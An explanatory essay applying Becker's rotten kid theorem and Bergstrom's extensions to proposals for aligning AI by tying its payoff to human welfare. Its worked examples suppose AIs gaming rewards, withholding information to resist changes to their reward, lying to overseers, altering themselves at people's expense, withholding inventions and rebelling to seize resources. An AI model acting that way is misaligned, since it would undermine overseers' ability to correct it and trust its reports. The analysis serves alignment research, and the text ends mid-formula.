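# When making an AI's payoff depend on human welfare aligns it

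## How an altruistic parent can get a selfish child to cooperate

Several proposals for making advanced AI systems safe would make an AI's payoff depend on how well people do. Developers could pay an AI to cooperate, keep it dependent on what people produce, reward it according to some measure of human welfare, or try to build an AI whose own goal is to help people. Each proposal raises the question of whether an AI that does well only when people do well will act in people's interest.

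Making one person's payoff depend on another's welfare does not necessarily align their interests. A salesman with a share in his firm's profits may still pad his expenses, because he keeps all of the extra money and bears only a small part of the loss. Whether he acts in the firm's interest depends on how each action available to him would change his total income. That in turn depends on who divides the money, when they do it, and what they know at the time.

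The best-known economic result on this problem in families comes from Gary Becker. In *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), he considered a household in which one member cares about all the others and gives them money, while the others may care only about themselves. He concluded that even the selfish members would act to make the family as a whole as rich as possible. He called this the "rotten kid" theorem, a name he credited to the Barro family, and returned to it in his 1981 book *A Treatise on the Family*.

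The *altruist* is the party whose objective rises with other parties' payoffs and who hands out transfers. In Becker's theory, this is the parent or household head. A *selfish agent*, Becker's "kid", maximizes only its own payoff. A *transfer* is money or another resource that the altruist gives to a selfish agent. A *payoff* is whatever an agent actually tries to increase. Becker's theorem is about payoffs, and an AI's payoff may differ from the reward signal that developers use in training, because training a system on a signal does not guarantee that it ends up pursuing that signal.

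The theorem doesn't require the parties to be related. Becker applied the same reasoning to a charitable donor and the recipients, whom he treated as a kind of synthetic family. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, suggests reading the altruist as a government that wants to maximize welfare and the selfish agents as private citizens.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a parent earns 80 and her child earns 20. She wants them to be equally well off, so she gives him 30 and each ends up with 50. The child then discovers a way to gain 10 that would cost his parent 15.

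If he does it, his income rises to 30 and hers falls to 65. The family now has 95, which she again divides equally, so each gets 47.5. Her gift shrinks from 30 to 17.5, so he gains 10 in income but loses 12.5 in gifts, which leaves him 2.5 worse off than if he had done nothing. If he can foresee this, he won't do it.

The same arithmetic applies to other things he might do:

| What the child does | Parent's income | Child's income | Transfer | Each ends with |
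|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Moves 10 from the parent to himself | 70 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Gains 10, costs the parent 15 | 65 | 30 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| Gives up 10, gains the parent 15 | 95 | 10 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Becker built his argument from the case where the child simply moves money. As long as the head of the family, here the parent, keeps giving to everyone, a change in who earns the family's income doesn't change what anyone consumes, because the head adjusts her gifts to undo it. A child who pockets 10 of the parent's money therefore gains nothing. Becker then imagined a selfish member who could take an action that lowers his own income by *b* and raises another member's by *c*. If *c* equals *b*, the head moves enough money back to leave both as they were. If *c* is larger than *b*, the family's total income rises, and the head will make the selfish member better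 off than before, provided she wants to spend some of any increase on him.

The economist Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent's ordinary generosity is what disciplines the child, not a threat to cut him off. She decides how much to give him by looking at how well off everyone is, so she need not know that he caused anything. If a storm had cost her 15 and luck had brought him 10, she would have reduced her gift by exactly as much as if he had caused both.

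### Why it works in general

The example used one family and one rule for dividing money. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005), an entry in the Palgrave dictionary of economics, sets out a version that covers any number of children and many rules of division.

There is one consumption good, which we can think of as money. Each child's payoff is the amount he consumes. The head's objective rises with her own consumption and each child's. The game has two stages. In the first, every member of the household chooses an action. The full list of actions, *a*, determines each member *i*'s personal income, mᵢ(a), and these incomes add up to total family income, m(a). In the second stage, the head sees the result and hands out transfers.

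Bergstrom's proof works backwards from the second stage.

1. Once everyone has acted, the total m(a) is fixed. The head picks the division of it that she likes best. Call the amount she wants member *i* to consume xᵢ(m(a)). It depends on the size of the total and not on who earned it.
2. To bring this about, she gives child *i* the difference between what she wants him to have and what he already has: xᵢ(m(a)) − mᵢ(a).
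3. The child therefore consumes his own income plus that difference. His own income appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and he is left with xᵢ(m(a)).
4. If the head gives every child more whenever the family has more, then xᵢ(m(a)) rises with m(a). The only way for the child to raise his own consumption is to raise the family total.

The argument depends on the cancellation in step 3. The child starts out caring about his own income, but under this arrangement it has no separate effect on what he ends up with.

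The head faces the same incentive, since a larger total lets her do better by her own lights. If she could dictate every action, she would choose the actions that make m(a) largest and then divide the proceeds as she does anyway. Economists call the outcome she would dictate the *altruist's first best*, and here she gets it without dictating anything. (With several children there is a small wrinkle. They all rank the outcomes in the same order, so the best joint plan is stable, but they could still get stuck on a worse one if a job needs two of them and each expects the other not to turn up.)

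The theorem covers how much a child will help as well as whether he will refrain from harm. If the child in the 80/20 family helps in his parent's business for *x* hours, her income rises by 6*x* and his falls by *x*², because the first hour is easy to spare and later ones cut into better-paid work. He wouldn't help at all if no gifts depended on it. But the family's total income is 100 + 6*x* − *x*², which peaks at 109 when he helps for three hours. Because he ends up with half the total, three hours is also his own best choice. His income falls to 11, hers rises to 98, and after she gives him 43.5, each has 54.5.

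Dijkstra derives this for the general case of one parent and one kid. Let b₀(x) and b₁(x) be the effects of the kid's action x on the parent's income and on his own. The parent's first best requires the marginal effects to cancel out, b₀′ + b₁′ = 0, which is also the condition for the largest family income. When the kid acts first and the parent gives afterwards, the transfer grows at the same rate as her income at the point he chooses, so his choice satisfies her condition. In the example, at three hours of help, a little more would raise both her income and the transfer at a rate of 6 per hour and lower his own income at the same rate, so he has no reason to do more or less.

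### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five things to be true:

- **A single good.** Everyone cares only about money, or about one thing that works like money.
- **Normal goods.** When the family's total rises, the altruist chooses to give each agent a higher payoff.
- **Positive transfers.** The altruist still gives each agent something after every action he might take.
- **An informed altruist.** She knows how well off each member is when she divides the total.
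- **The altruist acts last.** She sets the transfers after the agents have acted.

With a single good, a unit taken from the parent is always worth one unit to the child. Dijkstra explains that this stops the child from changing the terms on which his parent can help him. Becker knew that assuming a single good was a simplification. He wrote that with many goods, his conclusions hold if the parent is content to hand over general purchasing power. They can fail if she cares about particular things the child consumes, such as schooling, and wants her money spent on those. Children also care about what they do, and Bergstrom has worked out exactly how far the theorem extends to such cases, under a condition called conditional transferable utility.

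In consumer theory, a "normal good" is something a person buys more of as she gets richer. Here the parent "buys" her child's payoff. Suppose it were not a normal good, and she made sure he had exactly 50 whatever happened to the family's income. He would get 50 whether he cost the family 5 or earned it an extra 5, so he would have no reason to cooperate. Even a very generous parent gives her child a reason to cooperate only if his payoff rises with the family's total income. Friedman notes that when the parent's own consumption and the child's payoff are both normal goods, a change that benefits her by $5 and hurts him by $3 leads her to raise her transfer by at least $3 but less than $5, so they share the gain.

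The altruist needs to know what everyone has, though not who did what. Suppose the child in the 80/20 family takes the harmful action and hides the 10 he gains. His parent sees her own 65 and his original 20, a total of 85, and gives him 22.5 so that each appears to have 42.5. He actually has 52.5, more than the 50 he would have had if he had refrained. Biologists studying parents and offspring found the same difficulty. Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, report Richard Dawkins's suggestion that the young have private information about their own condition, which puts them in a strong position to get more from their parents by lying about it.

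If a parent irrevocably hands over her 30 at the start of the year, she cannot adjust the amount later. The child takes his 10 and ends with 60, and she ends with 35. Becker did not discuss the order of moves. Jack Hirshleifer was the first to point out that it matters.

### When there is no transfer

A parent's love isn't enough without the assumption of positive transfers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the total is still 100 and the same parent still wants to split it equally, but she earns 40 and the child earns 60. She would have to take 10 from him, and because she can only give money, none changes hands.

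Now the child considers the action that gains him 10 and costs his parent 15. His income would go from 60 to 70, and hers from 40 to 25. She wasn't giving him any money, so she has no gift to cut, and he keeps the entire 10. He therefore takes the action, and the family total drops to 95. The parent is as altruistic and the child as selfish as in the first example, and only the split of earnings has changed.

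A transfer that exists at the outset may not be enough either. Suppose the parent earns 55 and the child 45, so she gives him 5 and each has 50. If he takes the action, he has 55 and she has 40. She would no longer want to give him anything, and he is 5 better off than before. A child can lose at most his whole gift, so any action that gains him more than that leaves him better off, whatever it does to his parent. Bergstrom therefore requires the transfer to stay positive for all feasible actions.

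That ceiling is quite restrictive. Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, recounts an example from a 1976 article by Becker in which an egoist could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The egoist holds back because he would lose more than $800 in transfers. Collins objects that this works only while the transfers are large enough, and that one altruist in a group of ten could probably give each of the others very little. This seems right. He also says that if the egoist instead gained $5,000 and the altruist lost $800, the egoist would go ahead. That is true, but it doesn't by itself contradict the theorem. The group is $4,200 richer, and if the altruist was already giving enough, she can cut her gift by more than $800 and leave them both better off. The theorem fails if her gift was too small for her to recover the $800 by cutting it.

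Becker's result requires the parent to be rich as well as altruistic. In Bergstrom and Bergstrom's summary of the theorem, the household head is so much wealthier than the children that he chooses to give gifts to each of them.

### The child never comes to care

The child's attitude to his parent doesn't change in any of these examples. He wants money, and under the right arrangement he gets it by looking after the family's total income. Friedman likewise points out that the recipient acts like an altruist but doesn't care about the giver's welfare for its own sake.

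For Becker, an attraction of the theorem was that a family can get by with less love, because enough of it in one member leads all the others to behave as if they had it too. According to Collins, Becker's 1976 article calls the altruist an actual altruist, since she cares about the others' welfare, and the egoist a *simulated* altruist, who acts altruistically out of self-interest. By the time of his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), Becker had qualified the claim. He said that selfish people are induced to act as though they were altruistic "under some conditions", and referred his audience to the critics who had worked out those conditions.

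Whether a simulated altruist counts as an altruist depends on the definition. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, compare definitions based only on behaviour with definitions based on psychology, and judge that the psychological kind better reflects ordinary usage. By that standard, the rotten kid is not an altruist, however well he behaves. Collins doubts that there is a distinction between actual and simulated altruism from an evolutionary point of view.

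The distinction matters a lot, though, for predicting what someone will do next. Suppose a second child really does value a unit of his parent's money as much as a unit of his own. When the parent earns 80 and the child 20, both children turn down the action that gains the child 10 and costs her 15, so an observer could watch them for years without telling them apart. When she earns 40 and the child 60, the selfish child takes the action, but the caring child still turns it down because her loss of 15 outweighs his gain of 10. An AI that cooperates while people are paying it could be like either child, and its developers could not tell which from its good behaviour during that time.

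## Setting a proposal out as a game

The statement "this AI does well only when people do well" could describe either the selfish child or the caring one. To find out which, it helps to set out the proposal as economists model the household, by listing the players, what each wants, and the order in which they act.

### What to write down

Suppose a company announces that it will give an advanced AI 5% of its profits, so that the AI has a stake in the company's success. To describe this proposal as a game, we also have to specify who is altruistic, who is selfish, what one side can transfer to the other, who acts last, and what each side observes.

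The company may not be an altruist. A company that pays the AI 5% of its profits in exchange for work is honoring a bargain, and the AI keeps whatever else it can get. If the AI finds a way to gain 10 that reduces the company's profits by 15, the AI's payment falls by only 0.75, so it comes out 9.25 ahead. Becker's parent would have taken the extra 10 into account when deciding how much to give.

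It is also not obvious what the AI wants. People can give it money or computing power in any amount. But if it wants never to be modified, or wants the world arranged in some particular way, they may have nothing it wants that they are willing to give.

The order of moves can reverse the prediction. Dijkstra analyses a game with one altruist and any number of selfish agents. Under the rotten kid theorem, the altruist gets her first best only when the selfish agents move before she does. Under the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people who expect help do less to help themselves, she gets it only when they move after her. Either result could apply to a proposal that doesn't specify the order.

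A game also includes what each side observes. People need to know what the AI has gained, including anything it has hidden, and the AI needs to foresee how they will respond. Economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* summarizes economists' findings that getting one party to act for another tends to be harder when the agent has more hidden information and hidden actions, when outcomes are noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. All of these conditions could apply to a large team of AIs.

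### Three ways to depend on human welfare

Proposals of this kind fall into three groups, according to who is altruistic. No published paper appears to apply the rotten kid theorem to AI, so assigning the family's roles to people and AIs is an inference from the economics, not an established result.

A *paid AI* is selfish and receives transfers from people who care about the total. The rotten kid theorem directly covers only this group. If people are the parent and the AI is the child in the 80/20 family, the AI would turn down the action that gives it 10 and takes 15 from them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to pay AIs for cooperating, comes close to this case. Most of the proposal describes a bargain in which an AI that rebels and fails loses its future pay. But it also raises the possibility that AIs' own welfare matters morally, which would give people a reason to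 be altruistic towards them.

A *dependent AI* draws its income from what people produce, and nobody is altruistic. Suppose people produce 100 and the AI takes 30% of it. The same action would bring the AI 10 and cut output to 85. The AI would go ahead, because its income would rise from 30 to 35.5. It would refuse only if its share were more than two-thirds, which would be a poor result for the people, who would keep less than a third of what they produce.

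Markets can also make a selfish AI depend on people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) models an economy in which machines build new machines. In the ideal case, where people can precisely understand and predict every AI system, market prices lead even badly misaligned, self-interested machines to use resources efficiently. This result relies on a standard theorem about competitive markets and assumes no altruism. But it requires far more transparency than anyone now has, and an efficient outcome can still leave people very poor if they own little to begin with.

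A *caring AI* has human welfare as its only goal or as one of its goals. In Becker's terms it is an actual altruist, whereas a paid AI is at best a simulated one. If it also has resources to hand out, it takes the parent's role and people become the kids. The roles depend on money and motives rather than on age or intelligence. Bergstrom notes that Becker also meant the model to cover couples in which one adult earns much more than the other, who is then the "kid". When the AI is the parent, the rotten kid theorem describes how selfish *people* will behave towards an AI that helps them. The theorem assumes that the AI is altruistic, so it gives no reason to expect that it will be.

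*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a pure form of caring AI. Its objective is the discounted sum of the expected future rewards of every individual it knows of, with no separate term for its own gain. But the AI must estimate what people find rewarding, and Hewson assumes that their reward functions resemble the AI's. If they don't, the AI could work to give people things they don't want. Other proposals of this kind include assistance games, in which a machine shares a person's payoff and has to learn what it is, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of giving AI something like maternal instincts.

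### How much an AI has to care

An AI could care about people and also want things for itself. The simplest way to write this down is:

payoff = own gain + α × human welfare

The weight α is how much of its own gain the AI would give up to make people better off by one unit. At α = 0 the AI is selfish, and at α = 1 it values a unit for people as much as a unit for itself. We assume for now that nobody makes transfers.

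If an action gains the AI 10 and reduces human welfare by 15, it changes the AI's payoff by 10 − 15α. The AI refuses if this is negative, which happens when α exceeds 10/15, or about 0.67. In general, the AI refuses when α exceeds its gain divided by the loss to people. If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 15, α must exceed about 66.7.

The larger number may look unreasonable, since the action would leave the AI and people together 985 richer. Someone who counted the AI's gains equally with people's would approve of it, particularly if the AI then shared the proceeds. But an AI with a weight below 1 wouldn't share them, because for each unit it gave away it would lose 1 and get back only α. For the same reason, it would take money from people whenever it safely could. A weight of 0.7 is enough to stop the wasteful action in the example, but stopping plain theft takes a weight above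 1.

An agent that cares only partly about others also helps only partly, and it can do less good than a selfish agent facing the right transfers. In the earlier example, a child who helps in his parent's business for *x* hours raises her income by 6*x* and lowers his own by *x*². Without gifts, a child who gives her income a weight of α relative to his own helps for 3α hours. If he cares half as much about her income as his own, he stops after an hour and a half, and the family earns 106.75. An entirely selfish child whose parent afterwards divides the family's income equally works the full three hours, and the family earns 109.

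Game theorists have calculated similar thresholds for many standard games. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction of everyone's total welfare to each player's payoff, and ask how large it must be before the best outcome for the group is stable. The answer depends on the most tempting deviation: what a player gains from it, divided by what the group as a whole loses. In the example, the AI gains 10 and the total falls by 5, which gives 2. This is the same threshold as 0.67 on another scale, because their total includes the AI's own gain. (Own gain plus twice the total is three parts own gain to two parts human welfare.)

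Apt and Schäfer prove that their threshold can be any positive number. In the tragedy of the commons, where several users share a limited resource, the threshold is infinite. When use is at the level that is best overall, a user who takes slightly more gains a definite amount while barely changing the total payoff, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. In terms of α, a user who values others even slightly less than himself will still take too much.

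*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured such thresholds in simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent kept a fixed share of its own reward, and the others split the rest. The researchers first trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered the share they kept until the group did about as well as it ever would. In one game, seven agents harvested apples, which grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked. The group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. At 29%, each agent gave another agent's reward about 0.4 times the weight of its own.

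In a second game, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the required weight was about 0.5. In one recorded run after training, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the apples others picked. These are small simulated worlds, and the researchers used only five training runs for each, so the exact weights matter less than the difference between them. A weight high enough to produce cooperation in one setting may be too low in another.

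A fixed weight can therefore stop being enough even if the AI's values don't change. An AI with α = 5 refuses every action whose gain is less than five times the harm. While it is weak, it may never find a harmful action that gains more than that, so it will look safe. As it becomes more capable, it will have more actions to choose from, and a single one above that threshold is enough for it to cause harm.

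Hanson says economists have not found that smarter agents cause more problems, all else equal, and that their models typically show only modest losses even though they assume perfectly rational agents. This doesn't conflict with the arithmetic here, which concerns what an agent can do, not how well it reasons. But all else is unlikely to stay equal, because a smarter AI will probably also discover or acquire new options. The finding therefore offers some reassurance about intelligence by itself, but little about growing power.

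### If the AI's own gain counts for less and less

The required weight grew so fast because the formula gives the thousandth unit of gain the same value to the AI as the first, though later units may be worth less. The table shows the weight an AI needs to refuse an action that lowers human welfare by 15, under three assumptions about how it values a gain of *g*. The three weights are almost the same when *g* is small.

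| AI's gain (*g*) | Constant value: *g* | Diminishing value: 100 ln(1 + *g*/100) | Bounded value: 100(1 − e^(−*g*/100)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 66.7 | 16.0 | 6.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 66,667 | 61.4 | 6.67 |

With diminishing value, the required weight still rises, but far more slowly. With bounded value, it stops rising, because no gain can be worth more than 100 to the AI. The most harm the AI will accept is then the bound divided by α, so an AI with α = 6.67 will refuse to do more than 15 units of harm, however large the prize.

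This limit covers a whole series of harmful actions only if the bound applies to the AI's total gain so far. If the AI values each new gain separately, it could do 14 units of harm for one gain, then another 14 for the next. And if the bound is on the AI's concern for human welfare instead of its desire for its own gain, the AI would accept any amount of harm for a large enough gain.

Forethought recommends training AIs to value resources in this bounded way. It gives figures for an AI that cares nothing for people and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. If the AI values every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If its valuation is strongly bounded and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough.

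But limiting how much the AI can gain doesn't make it care about anyone. Forethought acknowledges that an AI that is nearly certain of success would still rebel. An AI whose valuation levels off too quickly also has a reason to misbehave on a small scale, since it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. Developers can probably only approximate the valuation they want, although Forethought thinks a wide range would work.

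### Misalignment as an incomplete contract

Developers would have to specify what goes into the formula's term for human welfare. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this task with writing a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would perfectly align a worker with an employer, but writing one is routinely impossible. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap to fill when they know more.

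Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these problems in the design of reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour. Designers overlook side effects, limit engineering effort, and want behaviour that no known technique can teach, and they may also plan to revise the reward later. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

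People nevertheless manage to work under incomplete contracts. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over. A human worker with the same contract will walk around it, because she expects that if she broke it, her employer would charge her for the damage, others would think badly of her, or she would feel guilty. Law and custom have added a term to her contract that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out such terms by predicting what a community would condemn. They don't think a fixed list of norms would be enough, since nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

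Becker's parent deals with gaps in another way, by setting the transfers after her child has acted. If he breaks a vase, the family is poorer and she gives him less, even if she hadn't thought of vases in advance, so the transfers cover harms that nobody foresaw. They can't cover harms that she doesn't notice, though, and hidden information is also one of the main reasons why contracts are incomplete.

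Another remedy economists have for gaps in a contract is to sell the firm to the agent. He pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so he bears the full effect of decisions the contract couldn't cover. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent is to give an AI the true human utility function, which in the terms used here means building a caring AI. As a partial step, they suggest that the reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network might also depend on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity.

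An employee has his own interests, but an AI's goal is chosen by its designer, so in principle the designer and the AI share that goal. Conflict begins when the AI pursues a stated reward that differs from what people want. A sufficiently strategic AI might then withhold information to stop people from changing its reward. People might have to compensate it for accepting the change, on terms that depend on the original reward, even though they set out to build an AI that cared about them.

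Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the same framing to language models. They treat an action and its reward as a contract between developer and model, and well-known failures as gaps in that contract. For example, if the reward favours long answers, a model may learn to write longer answers that are no more helpful. To fill the gaps, they draw on social norms, economic methods for balancing the interests of different groups, and outside oversight and written principles. They deliberately leave out technical details and say the implications for language models remain underexplored. So far, the framing has been more useful for explaining why rewards fail than for producing tested solutions.

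Both papers assume that the AI pursues the reward. If the AI's payoff is something else, there is a second gap, between that payoff and the reward.

### Where the main proposals belong

This second gap makes it hard to classify the proposal to reward an AI according to a measure of human welfare. If training makes the AI want people to do well, the result is a caring AI. If the AI comes to want the reward itself, and people control the reward, the result is closer to a paid AI whose wages depend on the measure.

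| Proposal | Group | Who is altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Pay AIs to cooperate | Paid | People, if they adjust the payments to how everyone is doing; otherwise it is a bargain |
| Let an AI live off a share of human output | Dependent | Nobody |
| Have self-interested AIs trade with people in markets | Dependent | Nobody |
| Build an AI that shares a person's payoff and has to learn it (an assistance game) | Caring | The AI |
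| Give an AI maternal instincts or a motive of kindness | Caring | The AI |
| Reward an AI according to a measure of human welfare | Caring or paid, depending on what training produces | The AI, if it comes to want human welfare itself |

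## Checking whether the AI can change the price of its own payoff

Becker's proof assumed that everyone in the family cares about only one good, such as money. An AI that works for pay may also care about how it works, how closely people supervise it, or whether it keeps running. An agent with such concerns may be able to make itself easier to please, so that a given amount of money does more for its welfare. An altruist will usually do more for such an agent, so the agent can gain from an action that wastes resources.

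In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom gave examples of the theorem failing in this way and worked out which kinds of payoff avoid the failure. His condition matters most for proposals to pay AIs to cooperate.

### Lazy children and a night-light

In one of Bergstrom's examples, children decide how hard to work before their parent hands out money. Suppose a parent earns 80, and her child has twelve hours a day to divide between leisure and work that pays 10 an hour. He enjoys money only when he has time to spend it, so his payoff is his money multiplied by his hours of leisure. After he has worked, his parent divides the family's money to maximize the product of her own money and his payoff. She therefore splits the money equally, however long he worked.

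| Hours worked | Family's money | Each gets | Child's leisure | Child's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 5 | 130 | 65 | 7 | 455 |

The child works for two hours, which is best for him. His parent would like him to work for a little over five. Both would do better if he worked for five hours and she let him have 75, since his payoff would be 525 and she would have 55 instead of 50. But he knows that once he has done the work, she will prefer an equal split.

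The child gains by changing the *price* of his payoff, meaning how much money his parent must give up to raise it by one unit. When he has ten hours of leisure, each unit of money adds 10 to his payoff, so the price is a tenth of a unit. When he has seven hours, the price is a seventh. Working less gives him more leisure, which lowers the price, so his parent buys more of his payoff.

Bergstrom says a child can change the price of his own payoff when leisure and consumption are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. Dijkstra describes a child who can also do it by working less, if money matters less to him the more he has. Working less leaves him poorer, so the next unit of money matters more to him and his payoff becomes cheaper.

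Disliking work doesn't break the theorem by itself. Suppose that working *h* hours is as unpleasant to the child as losing *h*² in money, so his payoff is his money minus *h*². A unit of money is now worth one unit of payoff to him however long he works. The two payoffs add up to 80 + 10*h* − *h*², which peaks at 105 when he works five hours. The parent's rule now gives each of them half of that total. He gets 52.5 if he works five hours and 48 if he works two, so he works five.

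The second example is originally Becker's, and Bergstrom (1995) retells it in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*. A husband controls the family budget and gives generously to his wife. He likes to read at night, but the light disturbs her sleep. While he is away, an electrician offers to disconnect the light so that he would never know why it stopped working. Becker argued that even a selfish wife would refuse, because losing the light would make her husband worse off, much as a fall in family income would, and he would cut his gifts by enough to outweigh her better sleep.

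Whether she refuses depends on how the light enters their payoffs. Suppose the budget is 100 and the husband maximizes the product of their payoffs. If the light adds 15 to his payoff and takes 10 from hers, however much money they have, each ends up with 52.5 with the light and 50 without it, so she refuses, as Becker predicted.

Suppose instead that the light changes how much they enjoy their money. With the light, he gets 1 unit of payoff from each unit of money, and she gets only 0.8 because she is tired. Without it, he gets 0.7 and she gets 1. He splits the money equally in both cases, so disconnecting the light raises her payoff from 40 to 50 and lowers his from 50 to 35. She accepts the offer. This is wasteful, because he could have kept the light and given her 62.5 units of money, which would have given her the same payoff of 50 and left him with 37.5 instead of 35.

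### Which payoffs are safe

Bergstrom found that the theorem works when every agent's payoff has the form

Uᵢ = A(a) xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here *a* is the list of every agent's actions and xᵢ is the money agent *i* ends up with. Bᵢ(a) is how much agent *i* likes or dislikes the actions themselves, and it can differ between agents. A(a) is the payoff from each unit of money. It may depend on the actions, but it must be the same for every agent.

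To see why this works, add up all the payoffs. If m(a) is the family's total money, the sum is

F(a) = A(a) m(a) + ΣBᵢ(a)

This total depends only on the actions. After everyone has acted, moving a unit of money from one agent to another lowers one payoff by A(a) and raises the other by the same amount, so the altruist can divide the total however she likes. Economists call this *conditional transferable utility*, meaning that once the actions are fixed, payoff can move between agents at a rate that doesn't depend on what those actions were. If the agents' payoffs are normal goods to the altruist, every agent wants to make F(a) as large as possible.

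Agents therefore maximize total payoff, which is not always the same as maximizing total money. The child who found work unpleasant would have earned the most by working twelve hours, but the family's total payoff was highest when he stopped after five hours.

The condition allows agents to have different tastes. One may hate noise and another love it, as long as each feels equally strongly about it whether rich or poor. The condition also allows a pleasant house to make money more enjoyable, as long as it does so by the same factor for everyone. It excludes actions that make money more valuable to one agent than to another. The lazy child's leisure has this effect, as does the wife's decision to have the light disconnected in the second version of the story.

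### An AI that makes itself cheaper to please

Suppose an overseer has 100 units of computing power to divide between an AI and people. Each side gets one unit of payoff per unit of computing power. The overseer maximizes the product of the two payoffs, so she gives 50 units to each side.

The AI then finds that it can alter itself to get 1.5 units of payoff from each unit it receives. Its goals stay the same, but it now achieves more of them with the same computing power. The alteration uses resources and leaves only 78 units to divide. The overseer splits these equally, so people get 39 units and the AI turns its own 39 into a payoff of 58.5.

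| | Units to divide | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves itself alone | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The AI alters itself | 78 | 58.5 | 39 |
| Possible without the alteration | 100 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| The same improvement, shared with people | 78 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

The AI gains 8.5 and people lose 11. If the AI had not altered itself, the overseer could have given it the same 58.5 and left 41.5 for people, so the alteration wasted 2.5 units of people's payoff. But she wouldn't have chosen that division, because each unit given to the AI would have taken a full unit from people. After the alteration, it takes only two-thirds of a unit from them.

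The last row of the table shows why A(a) has to be the same for everyone. If the improvement had also given people 1.5 units of payoff per unit of computing power, the AI would still have gained the same amount, and people would have gained too.

The overseer can lose this way even if she never learns about the alteration. Her rule splits the units equally however much the AI gets from each one, so the AI gains from any alteration that multiplies its payoff per unit by 1.5 and destroys less than a third of the units. An AI that could multiply its payoff per unit by ten would be willing to destroy almost nine-tenths of them.

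An overseer who insisted on equal payoffs might avoid this problem. She would give the altered AI 31.2 units and people 46.8, so that each had a payoff of 46.8. The AI would do better to stay unaltered and get 50. But she has to know how much payoff the AI gets from each unit, which gives the AI a reason to lie. If the unaltered AI convinced her that it got only half a unit of payoff per unit received, she would give it 66.7 of the 100 units. The overseer who maximizes the product can ignore that lie, since she splits the units equally anyway.

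### What the frontiers look like

The possible divisions of payoff can be drawn on a graph with the AI's payoff on the horizontal axis and people's payoff on the vertical axis. If the AI leaves itself alone, they form a straight line from 100 on one axis to 100 on the other, called the *payoff frontier* for that action. If the AI alters itself, the frontier is flatter, running from 78 on the vertical axis to 117 on the horizontal axis.

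The two lines cross where the AI has 66 and people have 34. The old line is higher to the left of that point. The overseer chooses (50, 50) on the old line and (58.5, 39) on the new one. The second point gives the AI more, but it lies below the old line.

When frontiers cross, the better action depends on whom the altruist wants to favour. In Bergstrom's example, two people have $3 between them and can spend $2 of it on something they share. If they don't buy it, either person's payoff can be at most 3. If they do, the first person's can be at most 2 and the second's at most 4. The frontiers cross where the first person's payoff is 1 and the second's is 2, so buying the shared good is worthwhile only if the altruist wants the first person to get less than 1.

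In a second example, two people have $10 and can spend any part of it on a shared good. Each person's payoff is what he spends on himself plus a term that depends only on the amount of the shared good. They should spend $4 on the shared good however they divide the rest, so they can agree on that amount before deciding who gets what.

Payoffs of Bergstrom's form always produce frontiers that are parallel and nested (one lies entirely inside another). A higher F(a) moves the whole line outwards without tilting it, so the altruist can make every agent better off, and the assumption of normal goods ensures that she will.

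The lines need to be parallel as well as nested. Suppose the AI could invent something that doubled people's payoff per unit of computing power and increased the total to be divided from 100 units to 110. The new frontier would lie outside the old one everywhere. Before the invention, an overseer who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs would have given each side 50 units. Afterwards she would give people two-thirds of the units, because they would now make better use of them. Their payoff would rise to 146.7, while the AI's would fall to 36.7. The AI would therefore do better to withhold the invention, even though the gains were large enough to make both sides better off.

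### Dijkstra's more general condition

Bergstrom's altruist can only hand out money. Dijkstra lets her contribute in other ways, such as giving her time. He finds that an altruist who acts last gets her first best, whatever her altruistic objective, if and only if no selfish agent can manipulate the price of any selfish agent's payoff. A different condition applies to an altruist who acts first.

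If U₀ is the altruist's own payoff and yⱼ is what she gives to agent *j*, the price of *j*'s payoff is

Pⱼ = −(∂U₀/∂yⱼ) / (∂Uⱼ/∂yⱼ)

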